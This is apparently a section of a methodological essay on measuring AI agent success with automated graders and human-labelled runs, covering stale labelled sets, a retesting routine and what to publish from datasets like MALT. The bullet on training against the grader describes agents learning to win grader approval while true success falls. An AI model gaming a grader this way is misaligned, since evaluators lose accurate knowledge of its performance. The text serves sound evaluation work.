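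The labelled runs must be a random sample of the new agent's runs. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the labelled runs come from a collection with a different success rate. The Rogan-Gladen formula can handle that difference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods also assume that earlier results don't influence which runs people label next, although newer versions allow them to.

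### Why labelled sets go out of date

A labelled set can stop being representative even if every label in it is still correct.

- **New failures.** A better agent no longer makes the blatant mistakes that fill the old set, and the mistakes it still makes may be harder to recognise.
- **A changed scaffold.** In one of Li's pairs, a change of scaffold and settings left the true success rate almost unchanged (−0.4 points), but two graders reported improvements of 8 and 10 points.
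- **An updated grader.** The old labels remain usable, but the old error rates don't.
- **Longer runs.** Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web-agent runs in which three graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs and 18% to 48% in the longest. They did not rerun it, and length may not be the cause. If the refund grader's true positive rate fell from 90% to 45%, an agent with a true success rate of 50% would get a corrected rate of 18%.
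- **Training against the grader.** If developers reward an agent for the grader's approval, the agent may learn to produce whatever the grader approves of. Li cites research in which the score from a fixed reward model kept rising while the true reward fell. Error rates measured before such training say little about the agent afterwards, so the final evaluation needs human labels or at least a grader that played no part in the training.

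### A routine for retesting

A fixed set of old transcripts shows whether the grader has changed, and a random sample of new runs shows whether its error rates still apply. Li points out that the fixed set can't replace the random sample, because a new agent doesn't change the grader's verdicts on old transcripts.

1. **Regrade the fixed set.** The team does this on a schedule and after any change to the grader's model, instructions or input format. Some verdicts will change anyway. When Li sent the same patches to three graders again, they repeated their verdicts 88% to 92% of the time. If 10% of verdicts normally change, 30 or more changes in 200 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.
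2. **Label a random sample from each new agent.** Annotators work without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the sample includes runs that the grader didn't flag. With 100 runs of the second agent, about 64 would be failures. That is only just enough to distinguish a false positive rate of 35% from the earlier 20%.
3. **Compare the two results.**

| Verdicts on the fixed set | Error rates on the new sample | What to do |
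|---|---|---|
| Stable | Similar | Keep using the grader, and report the sample sizes |
| Changed | Similar | Measure the grader again on the full labelled set |
| Stable | Different | Use the new agent's own labels, and read the errors |
| Changed | Different | Regrade the new sample with the old grader version, if it is still available, to separate the causes |

4. **Update the labelled set.** The new sample can join it after the team has reported the results. The fixed set stays as it is, so that later checks remain comparable.

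The team should decide the sample size in advance. If it recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stops when the result looks clear, the interval can no longer be relied on to contain the true rate 95% of the time. Ameur and colleagues simulated 3,000 runs 200 times, recalculating the interval after each run. All the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of the repetitions. A method designed for continuous checking raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider.

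### What to publish

Publishing a labelled set lets others find its mistakes, but also lets developers train on it. The public part of MALT (7,179 of 10,919 runs) covers 169 of the 403 tasks and 18 of the 21 models. METR withheld the rest partly to keep some data for later tests, and invites researchers who need the full set to contact it.

This is a sensible compromise, because the published runs use only tasks that were already public. But they also reveal the labels, which a future grader may have seen in training. METR could check for this by comparing a grader's results on the public and withheld parts. The two parts contain different tasks, so a gap alone wouldn't prove contamination. METR could measure the gap without contamination by testing a grader trained before the October 2025 release.

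Withholding transcripts has a drawback too, because outsiders can't check whether the labels are right or notice that some accidental feature predicts them, as missing reasoning does in MALT. A team that keeps its transcripts private can still publish the rubric, the annotators' votes, the four counts for each kind of run and a random sample of transcripts. It can also offer to run other people's graders on the private transcripts. Since labelled sets go out of date anyway, the team can publish each private set once a new one replaces it.
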